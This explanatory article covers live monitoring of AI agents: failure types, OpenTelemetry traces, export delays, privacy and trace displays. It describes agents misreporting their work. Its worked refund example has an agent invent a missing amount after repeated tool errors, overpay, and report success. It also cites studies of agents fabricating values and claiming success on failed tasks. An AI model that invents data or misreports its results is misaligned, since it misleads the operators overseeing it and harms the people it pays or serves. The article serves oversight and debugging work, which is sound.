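# Live monitoring and display of AI agents' reasoning and tool calls

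## What an agent run contains and what can go wrong in it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, and reading what they return. Live monitoring means following those steps as the agent takes them. It includes recording the steps, showing them to a person, checking them automatically and noticing when an agent's behaviour changes over time. The aim is to catch a mistake while someone can still act on it, which matters most where agents send messages, change files or move money.

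A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the end. A monitor is any program or person that watches runs and can raise an alarm.

### The agent loop

A run begins with a request in ordinary language, which the model reads together with a list of the tools it may use. The model usually writes out its reasoning first, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. The model cannot carry out the call itself. A surrounding program, the harness, does this and adds the result or error message to the text that the model reads next. One round of reasoning, action and result is a step, and the steps continue until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops the run at some limit. The practice of reasoning before acting comes from a method called ReAct, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025)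 describe in *A Survey on AgentOps*.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop mathematically. The agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and the tools produce the next state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Most tests of tool use assume clean probabilities P₀, under which a valid call always returns what the documentation describes. Real tools time out, rename their fields or return incomplete answers, which changes the probabilities to some other Pₕ. The agent cannot directly observe whether P₀ or Pₕ applies. An error may clear on the next attempt or never, and a number may be out of date without being marked as such. Tian and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with such faults, each with at least one remaining way to reach the right answer, and the best model solved 51.3%.

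### A refund run

Suppose a shop asks an agent to total the refunds due on orders A, B and C and pay them. The true amounts are 40, 25 and 35, which makes 100. The run goes like this:

| Step | Reasoning text | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orders | List orders | A, B, C |
| 2 | Get the amount for A | Read refund, order A | 40 |
| 3 | Get the amount for B | Read refund, order B | 25 |
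| 4 | Get the amount for C | Read refund, order C | Error |
| 5 | Try again | Read refund, order C | Error |
| 6 | Try again | Read refund, order C | Error |
| 7 | The amount is "probably 55" | Pay 120 | Success |
| 8 | Report to the shop | None; final answer: three refunds paid, 120 in total | Run ends |

The shop has overpaid by 20.

### The main kinds of fault

Most of what monitors look for falls into six categories, several of which appear in these eight steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses nearly the same list.

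**Repeated calls.** Steps 4 to 6 of the refund run call the same tool with the same arguments. This counts as repetition under both the definition in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which requires at least three identical calls, and the one in *ToolMATH* (2026), which requires two. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark with deliberately broken tools that used a looser count, three or more calls in a row to the same tool, and found this in 22.2% of trials. But repetition is weak evidence of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones.

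**Ignored tool errors.** Retrying after an error is often sensible. The fault is at step 7, where the agent has received three error messages but continues as if it had received the amount.

**Invented facts.** No tool ever returned 55. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often agents state a wrong or unsupported value as fact, by breaking tools on purpose in 2,100 runs of four agents and comparing each final answer with the truth. The rate ranged from 5.5% of runs (DeepSeek-V4) to 25.9% (Llama-3.1-8B). The refund run is less typical than it looks. When the fault was permanent and the agent retried a visibly failing call twice, as here, 11.9% of 84 runs ended with a wrong or unsupported value and 69.0% ended with an honest report of failure. With one retry or none, 20.7% ended with a wrong or unsupported value.

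**Corrupted content** occurs when the call succeeds but the data are wrong or incomplete. The refund run would contain this fault if the tool had returned 55 for order C without an error. This seems to be the most dangerous tool fault. When Kaynar and colleagues cut a tool's output short, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. One agent received half of the rows, summed them, and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count that as fabrication, though every number in the sum was real. In 91% of the runs with degraded data, the agent repeated the call at most once, so it apparently hadn't noticed the problem.

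**Departure from the goal.** The agent completes a different task from the one it was given. For example, if it had paid A and B and then reported on "the available refunds", its arithmetic would have been right, but it would have done the wrong job. This kind of failure occurs within a single run. A lasting change across many runs is called drift and calls for different methods.

**Silent stopping** happens when a run ends with the work unfinished and the agent doesn't say so, for instance if it had written an empty message after step 6. Dubey's five-line check tests whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call, and it caught all seven silent stops that arose on their own in his runs.

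*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,268 bug-related posts and code samples from developers, mainly on Stack Overflow and GitHub. Crashes made up 60.6% of the bugs' effects on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Silent failures made up 1.6% and 5.6%, and endless loops less than 1% on both. These figures probably understate silent failures, because developers can only report what they have noticed.

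### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a much-cited attempt to systematically list the failures of systems in which several agents share a task. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading traces (the structured records of runs), about 150 in total, from five such systems. They based the categories on the faults they found, with no list prepared in advance. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their differences and rewrote the definitions until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

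Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the finished work. They based this taxonomy on human reading of traces, then used a judge model, a second language model that identifies faults in a run, to label the full collection of 1,642 traces. The frequencies therefore come mostly from the judge model. On traces that experts had also labelled, it found 77% of the faults, and its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77.

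The most common modes were repeated steps (15.7%), actions that did not match the preceding reasoning (13.2%), failure to recognise that the task was complete (12.4%) and disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%). The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so they are evidently shares of all the faults found, not of runs. They also come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer ones have long surpassed, so they are likely more out of date than the modes themselves.

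In MAST's terms, the refund run shows repeated steps, proceeding on an assumption instead of asking, and incomplete checking. The taxonomy has no entry for a broken tool or an invented number, because Cemri and colleagues concentrated on failures that better system design could reduce. Later lists cover some of what it leaves out. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes a group for action failures, such as tool runtime errors, and Zhang and colleagues define ten faults in an agent's environment by the sign each leaves in the trace.

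### Why a failed run can look healthy

An agent's final answer can claim success even when the run failed. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that operated a desktop computer through 361 tasks. Its mean score was 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4, but it failed 71 tasks. It ended 64 of those failed runs by claiming success, and 61 of the 64 claims mentioned no obstacle. The agent had an explicit way to declare failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls. It was sometimes more candid in its reasoning text. In one failed run, it wrote there that it had "been going in circles" and then reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

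The pattern can occur without deception. At step 8 of the refund run, the model writes its report from text in which 120 already appears as a completed payment. The word "probably" appears one step earlier, and nothing requires the model to repeat it.

Server logs record whether each call worked, but a call can work and still be the wrong one to make. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Agent System Operations*. A patient tells a medical scheduling agent to keep an old appointment until a new one is confirmed, but the agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code. The agent's mistake was the order of the calls, which someone reading the log can recognize only if they know what the patient asked for.

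The refund run leaves three errors in the log, although an operator who sees retries all day might overlook them. If the tool had returned the wrong value, 55, instead, the log would contain no errors. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any hard error signal.

### What one can still prevent, and when

Someone watching the refund run live can stop it after step 6, before any money leaves the account. A reviewer who reads it a minute after it ends can correct the books, ask for 20 back and hold the next run. A developer who debugs it a week later can repair the tool or rewrite the agent's instructions, but this helps only future customers.

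Wang and colleagues tested how much it helps to catch an agent's mistakes early. They built 32 small workflows, such as refunds, ran each three times, and planted one bad decision in 72 of the 96 runs. Some mistakes, such as changing the wrong order, had effects that no later correction could undo. Without intervention, 25.0% of runs reached the right result and 50.0% avoided unsafe operations. Repairing runs after they ended raised the share of correct results to 99.0% but left the share of safe runs at 50.0%. When a detector could interrupt the agent during the run, 97.9% of results were correct and 87.5% of runs were safe. The detector caught all 72 bad runs and disturbed none of the 24 clean ones, partly because the researchers had planted the faults themselves. Some harmful actions still went through before the next check.

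The questions to ask also differ across the three moments. In *CatchBench* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues ask whether a run in progress is heading for failure, and whether a finished run failed, at which step and from what kind of fault. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues formally define step *i* as the faulty one if the run failed but would have succeeded had step *i* been replaced with a correct step. By this definition, step 7 is the faulty step in the refund run, provided the agent had another way to get the amount for C. Finding the faulty step is hard even with the whole trace. On 126 failed runs in CatchBench, methods ranked the right step first between 4.8% and 45.2% of the time, depending on the method.

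### How to measure a monitor

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 runs, of which 50 are faulty:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Healthy runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of faulty runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs on which it raises one, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Because healthy runs far outnumber faulty ones, even this 10% rate makes 95 of the 125 alarms false, so the person who answers them will waste their time about three times out of four.

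Both figures depend on the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two faulty runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the faulty run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

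Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the end of a failing run. In the refund run, an alarm at step 6 has a lead time of two steps and can save the money. An alarm just after the payment at step 7 still has a lead time of one step, but it is too late to save the money, so interpreting lead time requires knowing when the harm occurs.

Kumar and colleagues set their monitor to allow false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. It raised them on 6.6% and caught 42.3% of the failures, at a median of 31 steps before the run ended. A related score they computed over finished runs had an AUROC of 0.828.

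## Recording reasoning and tool calls as they happen

A monitor can judge only the steps that a program has recorded, and it can prevent harm only if it receives the record before the harm occurs. Many monitoring tools accept records in the OpenTelemetry format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets standards for how software reports its activity.

### The refund run as a trace

The trace of a run consists of spans, which are timed entries for single operations such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has a name, a start and end time, a status and a list of named fields. It also holds its own ID, the trace's ID and the ID of its parent, the span that caused it. Spans can arrive in any order, so the receiving program uses the parent IDs to rebuild the run as a tree. The root of the tree is the one span without a parent.

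OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the operations standard names. `invoke_agent` covers the agent's work from request to final answer, `chat` covers one call to the model, and `execute_tool` covers one use of a tool. Under these conventions, the refund run has sixteen spans, with span 1 as the root and the parent of all the others. The times and the model name, m1, are illustrative.

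| Span | Name | Time (s) | Status | Content, if switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent refund-agent | 0.0–17.8 | Unset | Total the refunds on A, B and C and pay them |
| 2 | chat m1 | 0.0–1.5 | Unset | Find the orders |
| 3 | execute_tool list_orders | 1.5–1.7 | Unset | Result: A, B, C |
| 4 | chat m1 | 1.7–2.9 | Unset | Get the amount for A |
| 5 | execute_tool read_refund | 2.9–3.1 | Unset | Argument: A. Result: 40 |
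| 6 | chat m1 | 3.1–4.2 | Unset | Get the amount for B |
| 7 | execute_tool read_refund | 4.2–4.4 | Unset | Argument: B. Result: 25 |
| 8 | chat m1 | 4.4–5.5 | Unset | Get the amount for C |
| 9 | execute_tool read_refund | 5.5–7.5 | Error | Argument: C. No result |
| 10 | chat m1 | 7.5–8.6 | Unset | Try again |
| 11 | execute_tool read_refund | 8.6–10.6 | Error | Argument: C. No result |
| 12 | chat m1 | 10.6–11.7 | Unset | Try again |
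| 13 | execute_tool read_refund | 11.7–13.7 | Error | Argument: C. No result |
| 14 | chat m1 | 13.7–15.6 | Unset | The amount is "probably 55" |
| 15 | execute_tool pay | 15.6–16.0 | Unset | Argument: 120. Result: success |
| 16 | chat m1 | 16.0–17.8 | Unset | Three refunds paid, 120 in total |

A span that ends without an error normally has the status "Unset". The payment and the run as a whole both have this status because neither operation produced an error. Each of the three failed calls has an `error.type` field that identifies the failure as a timeout. Waiting for order C took six of the 17.8 seconds.

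Programs differ in how they set the status. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes an outer span for each tool call and an inner one for its execution. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the inner span gets the status "Error" when a tool fails, so someone who searches the outer spans for errors won't find the failure.

### Required fields and optional content

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields on every `invoke_agent` span, the operation name and the model provider's name. It also requires `error.type` if the operation failed, and the agent's name and version, the conversation identifier and the requested model when these are available. It recommends but does not require token counts, the model that responded and the reason it stopped generating.

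The recording code leaves out the model's input and output messages, its system instructions and its tool definitions unless someone opts in to recording them. The message format in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for a tool call's arguments and result, so recording messages captures those too.

Without recorded content, the last column of the table is empty. A monitor could still detect three timeouts in a row, but it couldn't tell that the agent had repeated itself. Spans 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 all use the same tool, and only the arguments show that the last three were the same call. The invented 55 and the payment of 120 would also be missing.

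Even when content logging is turned on, the logs may not include the reasoning text. Claude Code, for example, can log each model response, but Anthropic excludes the thinking blocks from those log entries. Separately, a provider may not release the full reasoning text at all.

### The status of the conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. In April 2026, its documentation marked the fields specific to generative AI as "Development" and only general fields, such as `error.type`, as "Stable". OpenTelemetry has since replaced that text with a short notice, *Moved*, which directs readers to a separate repository. In June, the repository had no release, and its front page still had "TODO" in place of the schema's address. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the status was still "Development", with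 no official release. The project's generative-AI group had formed more than two years earlier, in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (Greptime, 2026).

Field names can still change, which matters to anyone who writes rules over traces. OpenTelemetry says existing recording code should keep the names it already uses, from version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions, until a user opts in to the newest ones. Two agents in one company can therefore report the same fact under different names. A rule written for one name matches nothing in the other agent's traces and raises no error. It seems prudent to store the version of the conventions with every trace and to retest the rules after each upgrade.

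### Where to put the recording code

Code inside the agent framework, the program that runs the loop, usually gives the fullest record. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes a single option that makes Docker Agent export spans for each turn, model call, tool call and hand-off to another agent. Such a framework can record the command an agent ran and its output, but not what happened inside the tool, such as which files a script changed. The main drawback is the labour involved. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) explains that someone must find suitable places in each framework to attach the code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project's engineers have been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing it.

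A wrapper around the model client, the library through which a program calls the model, takes much less work. Raindrop's *Claude Managed Agents (Beta)* tells developers to wrap Anthropic's client once, after which the wrapper records sessions and tool calls automatically. With an ordinary client, where the harness runs the tools itself, a wrapper captures the model's request for a tool but captures the result only when the harness sends it back in the next model call. If the refund agent's harness crashed just after step 7, the wrapper would have recorded the request to pay 120 but not whether the payment went through.

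Many coding agents also offer hooks, scripts that the agent's program runs at fixed points, for example just before a tool call. A hook that runs then receives the call before it takes effect and can block it, so it can prevent actions as well as record them. Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier that appears in both the hook's data and the exported log, so an operator can join the two. But a hook that runs before a tool has no result to record, and the agent has to wait for it, so a slow check delays every step. Each hook is also specific to one product.

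A proxy sits between the agent and the services it calls. The only change the agent needs is a new address, and one proxy can cover many agents. Proxies vary greatly in what they record. Redpanda's *Self-Managed Agent Telemetry Reference* describes a gateway that records spending, tokens and latency for the calls routed through it, but the prompts, responses and tool calls appear only if the agent exports its own spans. Cloudflare's Traces, which entered open beta in October 2026, records the proxy's own work, such as security rules, caching and routing, as spans. From 1 December, Cloudflare charges by the volume of data it takes in and keeps, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Traces Turns the Proxy Layer into OpenTelemetry Spans* (2026). No proxy can record a tool that runs locally and sends nothing through it.

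Model providers can record traces on their own servers. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces from its platform to any tool that accepts OpenTelemetry data. *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) lists agent turns, model calls and tool uses among the spans, with latency, tokens and identifiers. The export covers Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the agent loop; the Messages API, through which developers call the model directly; and Anthropic's software libraries. The libraries export traces automatically, but customers must enter a destination in Anthropic's console for the other two. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reports that by 4 November the supported destinations included MLflow, from the data company Databricks.

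Provider export takes little work from the customer, but its coverage depends on who runs the tools. If the refund agent called the Messages API from the shop's own server, the payment would happen outside Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic could record only the payment request and whatever result the shop's program sent back. The export also isn't always live. According to Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, customers fetch the traces through an API, and automatic sending is only planned.

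The recording method furthest from the agent's own code works from the operating system. eBPF is a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and observe other programs without changing them. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of its eBPF recorder on 30 October 2026. It recognises calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as well as tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It can also record the content of encrypted connections without breaking the encryption. The recorder generally needs Linux kernel 5.8 or later. It also needs administrator rights or equivalent permissions, which is a lot of access to give a monitor. OpenTelemetry warns that it can't always recover details specific to an application, and lists known problems such as metrics that stay missing after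 a restart and a user's report of child spans that began before their parents. The project's developers claimed in 2025 that it uses very little processor time and memory.

AgentSight, a research system that Zheng, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses eBPF to connect what an agent writes to what it does on the machine. It reads the encrypted traffic between the agent and its model, and watches the kernel for events such as new processes and opened files. It then matches the two streams, partly by timing and by which process started which, and a second model analyses the result. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3%, and used the system to detect an attack through planted instructions, a wasteful reasoning loop and a bottleneck between several agents. These case studies show that the method can work, but they don't measure its recall or false-alarm rate.

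For the refund agent, recording in the framework and a hook before the payment tool would probably be enough. An agent with a command line also needs recording in the operating system, because a script can delete files or open connections without any trace in the reasoning text or the tool's output.

### From the agent to the screen

The fastest method is to stream the model's output directly, without using traces. The model returns its output piece by piece as it writes, and the application can pass each piece straight to a screen or a checking program. Streaming adds little delay beyond the network's, but the application must work out which text belongs to which step.

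A program normally exports a span only after it has ended, because the span has no end time or final status until then. If a tool hangs for ten minutes, its span is missing from the trace during that time, and the root span arrives last.

Finished spans then wait for the next batch. By default, Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude Code exports traces and logs every 5 seconds and metrics, such as running token totals, every 60 seconds, according to the company's documentation. Even 5 seconds can be too long. In the refund run, the third timeout ends at 13.7 seconds and the payment starts at 15.6, 1.9 seconds later. If batches leave every 5 seconds and the timeout ends at a random point between two of them, the third error is exported before the payment starts only 1.9 ÷ 5 = 38% of the time. The network and the monitor then add their own delays. With a batch every second, the error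 is always exported before the payment starts, but network traffic is more frequent.

The spans wait in a buffer in memory. Many installations then send them to a collector, a separate program that filters and forwards telemetry and often keeps its own buffer. The collector adds a delay that depends on its settings and grows if the destination is slow or down. Finally, the monitoring tool processes the spans. Manifest, a small monitoring project, decodes each batch, sorts the spans by type, calculates cost and duration, stores everything and only then notifies open dashboards. Fiddler, a monitoring company, tells users of its Claude Code integration to expect traces on screen within 30 seconds, so the refund run, which takes less than 18 seconds, could finish before its trace appears.

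A person watching a dashboard built on exported spans may well be looking at a run that has already finished. That delay is fine for correcting the books a minute later, but a check that must stop a payment should run in a hook or in the harness, where the payment can't start until the check has finished.

Sampling means keeping only some traces, usually to save money. Agents produce a lot of text, and CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes coding agents' telemetry as expensive to store and hard to make sense of. The simplest method is to choose which traces to keep when a run begins. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a setting for this that applies to the root span and ranges from 0, which drops every trace, to 1, which keeps them all.

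Sampling at the start adds no delay, but it discards faulty and healthy runs at the same rate. If the monitor in the earlier example, which catches 30 of 50 faulty runs, receives only a tenth of the traces, it will catch about 3, and its recall will fall from 60% to 6%. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, requested model, and server address and port available for the sampling decision, but these don't help much because none of them shows whether the run will go wrong.

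The alternative is to wait until the run has ended to decide which traces to keep, for instance by keeping every trace that contains an error. The sampler must hold all the spans until then, so anything downstream gets them too late for live use. Keeping traces with errors would save the refund run because of its three timeouts, but might discard a run in which a tool returned a wrong number without an error. It makes sense to let the monitor read everything first and sample only what goes into storage.

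### How spans get lost or orphaned

Parent links are easy to record within one program. When work passes to another process, machine or agent, the caller has to send its identifiers along. It usually sends them in `traceparent`, a short string standardised by the web standards body W3C that contains the identifiers of the trace and the calling span. Programs send this string as a header on a web request or as an environment variable, a setting that a new process receives when it starts.

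Suppose the refund agent hands the payment to a second agent in another process. If the second agent receives `traceparent`, the payment appears in the tree under the hand-off. Otherwise, the second agent starts a new trace, and the operator sees the three timeouts in one trace and the payment of 120 in another that doesn't show why it was made.

Trace context can be lost in many places, as Claude Code shows. It passes `traceparent` to the shell commands it runs, and it nests a sub-agent's spans under the tool call that started the sub-agent. But in interactive sessions it ignores any `traceparent` from outside, to avoid picking up a stray one. It doesn't send the header to third-party model providers. By default, it also omits the header when a customer routes model calls through a proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. The same switch controls whether shell commands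 receive `traceparent`, so they lose it too. Anthropic documents a setting that turns both back on.

A child process also needs export settings that specify where to send its spans. Claude Code doesn't pass its own settings to the programs it starts, so a script can have the right parent link and still fail to export its spans.

An orphan is a span whose parent never arrives. A crash can easily produce orphans because the root span ends last. If someone kills the refund agent's process during step 8, the monitoring tool may already hold fourteen finished spans that all point to a root it will never receive. Any spans still in the buffer are lost. A normal exit is safer, but Claude Code allows only a short time to send the remaining spans, and a slow collector can fail to receive them in time.

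Export can also fail entirely. If the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, Claude Code by default continues the run and drops the telemetry without reporting an error to the application. An operator can turn on diagnostic messages for these failures, but distinguishing lost data from a period with nothing to send takes deliberate testing.

A conversation identifier on every span lets an operator gather the pieces of a broken trace, but it doesn't restore which step caused which. Sequence numbers alone may not be enough to put log entries in order. Claude Code numbers its entries but restarts the count with each new process, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the numbers only to break ties.

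Records omit some content by design. Claude Code can attach a tool's output to its span, but only if the call succeeds. If the call fails, the error message appears in a separate log entry, and only if the operator has turned on tool details. Claude Code also truncates long content, by default at 60 KB for a tool's output and 512 characters for each value in the logged arguments. If a row seems to be missing from a large table, a monitor should first check whether truncation removed it.

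### The privacy cost of stored traces

The prompts and tool results that make a trace useful often contain the data a company least wants to copy. A customer may type a medical detail into a prompt, and a tool may return a whole customer record when the agent needed only one number. Once this data is in a trace, people without access to the original database may be able to read it. If the company uses an outside monitoring service, that service also holds the data.

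OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. An older version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required that users be able to turn off the capture of prompts and listed privacy as the first of three reasons.

Claude Code exports durations, model names and tool names by default, and has separate switches for exporting prompts, tool details and tool content. Anthropic advises leaving these switches off unless the system that receives the data is approved to store it. Fiddler, which can't evaluate text it never receives, recommends turning all three on. Turning on the switch for prompts also exports the model's responses, unless the operator has explicitly set the switch for responses to off.

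Anthropic offers a fuller export, meant for audits, for Claude's agents in Microsoft Office. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes spans that include the user's prompt and the tool executions. With a custom collector, these spans go only to the customer, who therefore controls how long to keep them and how to encrypt them. Anthropic also shows the content of Managed Agents sessions in its console, but only to developers and administrators, according to *セッショントレーシング* (Session tracing).

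A company can keep the content of a run for less time than its other records. It can run the checks that need content close to the agent, and keep the timings, statuses and results of those checks for months. It can put the prompts and tool results in a store with tighter access and delete them after a few days, except for runs that raised an alarm. The refund shop would then still have the "probably 55" when someone asks for the 20 back, without keeping every customer's orders for a year.

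## Showing a run on screen so that a person can find the fault

Few people could find a fault by reading a raw trace. Even the short refund run produces sixteen spans. A display has to hide most of the trace at first, and what it shows largely determines which faults a person will notice.

### Five views of one trace

Most displays combine several of the views below, and a program can build them all from the same spans. The table applies to traces that include content.

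| View | How a program builds it | What it makes obvious in the refund run | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event list | Prints each event in order of time | The same call fails three times in a row | That no tool returned the 55, unless the reader checks |
| Timeline | Draws each span as a bar from its start to its end | Waiting for order C takes a third of the run | The invented 55; the payment is an ordinary short bar |
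| Call tree | Indents each span under its parent | Three failed calls under the refund agent | Any link between the 55 and the payment |
| Graph of agents and tools | Merges all calls to a tool into one node and draws arrows between nodes | Five calls to the refund tool, three of them failed | Which order failed, and the invented amount |
| Summary with expandable detail | Gives a few lines of text, each linked to its spans | The guessed amount, if the summary lists assumptions | Every fault, if the summary repeats the agent's final answer |

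Researchers have built such displays since at least 2024, when AgentLens offered visual analysis of how language-model agents behave. *TraceView* (2026) presents a viewer for agents that repair programs and cites AgentLens as earlier work.

The event list is the simplest view and the easiest to update live. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, displays a run as a sequence of turns, each with a thought, an action and an observation shown in different styles. Users can switch to the raw text of the model's context and mark individual thoughts and actions as good or bad. The tool loads saved runs, and Desmond and colleagues report no user study. A list like this shows the words "probably 55", although the reasoning text may not reflect how the model arrived at the number.

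Timelines are good for finding slow steps. A live timeline needs a separate event when each call starts, so that it can show a tool that is still hanging as a bar with no end yet.

A call tree adds little to the display of the refund run, since fifteen of the run's spans are direct children of the root. The tree becomes useful when agents hand work to each other. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) describes a dashboard with a tree of model calls and tool actions on the left and the selected step's timing, variables and graphs on the right. Pie charts show where the time and tokens went.

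Some graphs merge several actions into one node and lose the order of events. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool for coding agents that keeps this order by giving every action its own node. A node's size shows how long the action took, its opacity shows the tokens used, and failed actions are red. The graph grows while the agent works.

Red nodes attract attention, but a person can't tell from the colour which errors matter. One VibeTrace user found three red nodes in a run that should have produced a web page. The first was a search tool's rate limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent lacked the tool for writing files, so it never saved the page. The user had to open the nodes and read the final summary to learn this. In the refund run, the three timeouts would be red, but the payment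 that did the damage wouldn't be.

Summaries carry the greatest risk because a person or a model has already decided what to leave out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short result can hide the point where the decisive action occurred. A summary of the refund run might read "obtained the amount for C after several attempts", which would present three errors and a guess as a success. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) propose four levels of detail for conversations with reasoning models: an overview, a summary of each exchange, grouped stages of reasoning, and the original passages. Each summary would keep a count of the steps it covers and any unresolved disagreement between them, so that grouping couldn't hide a contradiction. They have built a prototype, but the full set of levels is still a proposal, and they report no user results.

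### Long runs and rewinding

Some runs are too long for anyone to watch in full. ResearchGym, a test environment from Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), gives agents research tasks that take 12 to 24 hours. It logs commands and code edits as actions and all system output as observations, and it encourages the agent to save regular snapshots of its files. A person can monitor the run through a lightweight graphical interface. In trials with an agent based on GPT-5, performance stopped improving after about nine hours. A chart of the score over time would show this at a glance, while a list of events could hide it because plausible activity would keep appearing.

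A person who finds a fault may also want to change the step that caused it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (CHI 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets a developer edit an earlier message between agents, reset the conversation to that point and run it again. In the first part of its user study, six people used the tool to summarise the errors in two failed runs. In the main part, participants had 30 minutes to debug one failing run by a team of five agents. They all had every feature, so this part could show how people use rewinding but not whether they find more faults with the tool than with a plain log.

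VibeTrace also lets a user fork a run from an earlier action and keeps both branches on screen. One user did this when an agent chose a visual style for an application without asking. He kept the earlier discussion of features, restarted the run from just before the coding began, and told the agent to agree on the design with him first.

Rewinding restores the agent's context but doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. If the shop's operator reset the refund run to step 6 after the payment, the customers would still have the 120, and the agent might pay them again. A display with a rewind button should therefore mark the later actions it can't undo.

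### Whether people find more faults

Most studies of these displays show that people can answer questions about a run faster. The evidence that they find more faults is thinner.

Yan and colleagues gave 20 people with experience of coding agents ten excerpts from recorded runs, half as VibeTrace graphs and half as ordinary terminal output. Each excerpt came with one multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graphs and 76% with the terminal output, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. The difference is large, but the excerpts were short and the questions told people what to look for, whereas someone watching a live run has to work that out themselves.

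Smaller studies suggest the same. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds per question with a new interface and 145 with the agent's own dashboard. The gains were statistically significant for questions about how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced, which mostly require looking things up. In *AgentStepper* (2026), three of five people with an interactive debugger found a bug in a program-repair agent, compared with one person in the control group. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people using a graph gave 21 correct answers out of 25, but everyone saw the two interfaces in the same order and the tasks may have favoured visual search.

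The most informative results come from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, worked in a web browser and displayed its plan, its actions, summaries and screenshots.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, closely resembled the invented 55. The agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

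The second study compared three new ways of condensing a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions, a written account linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked account and 65% with the checklist. The three displays covered different tasks, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. That may help explain the flowchart's low score, since a flowchart shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step.

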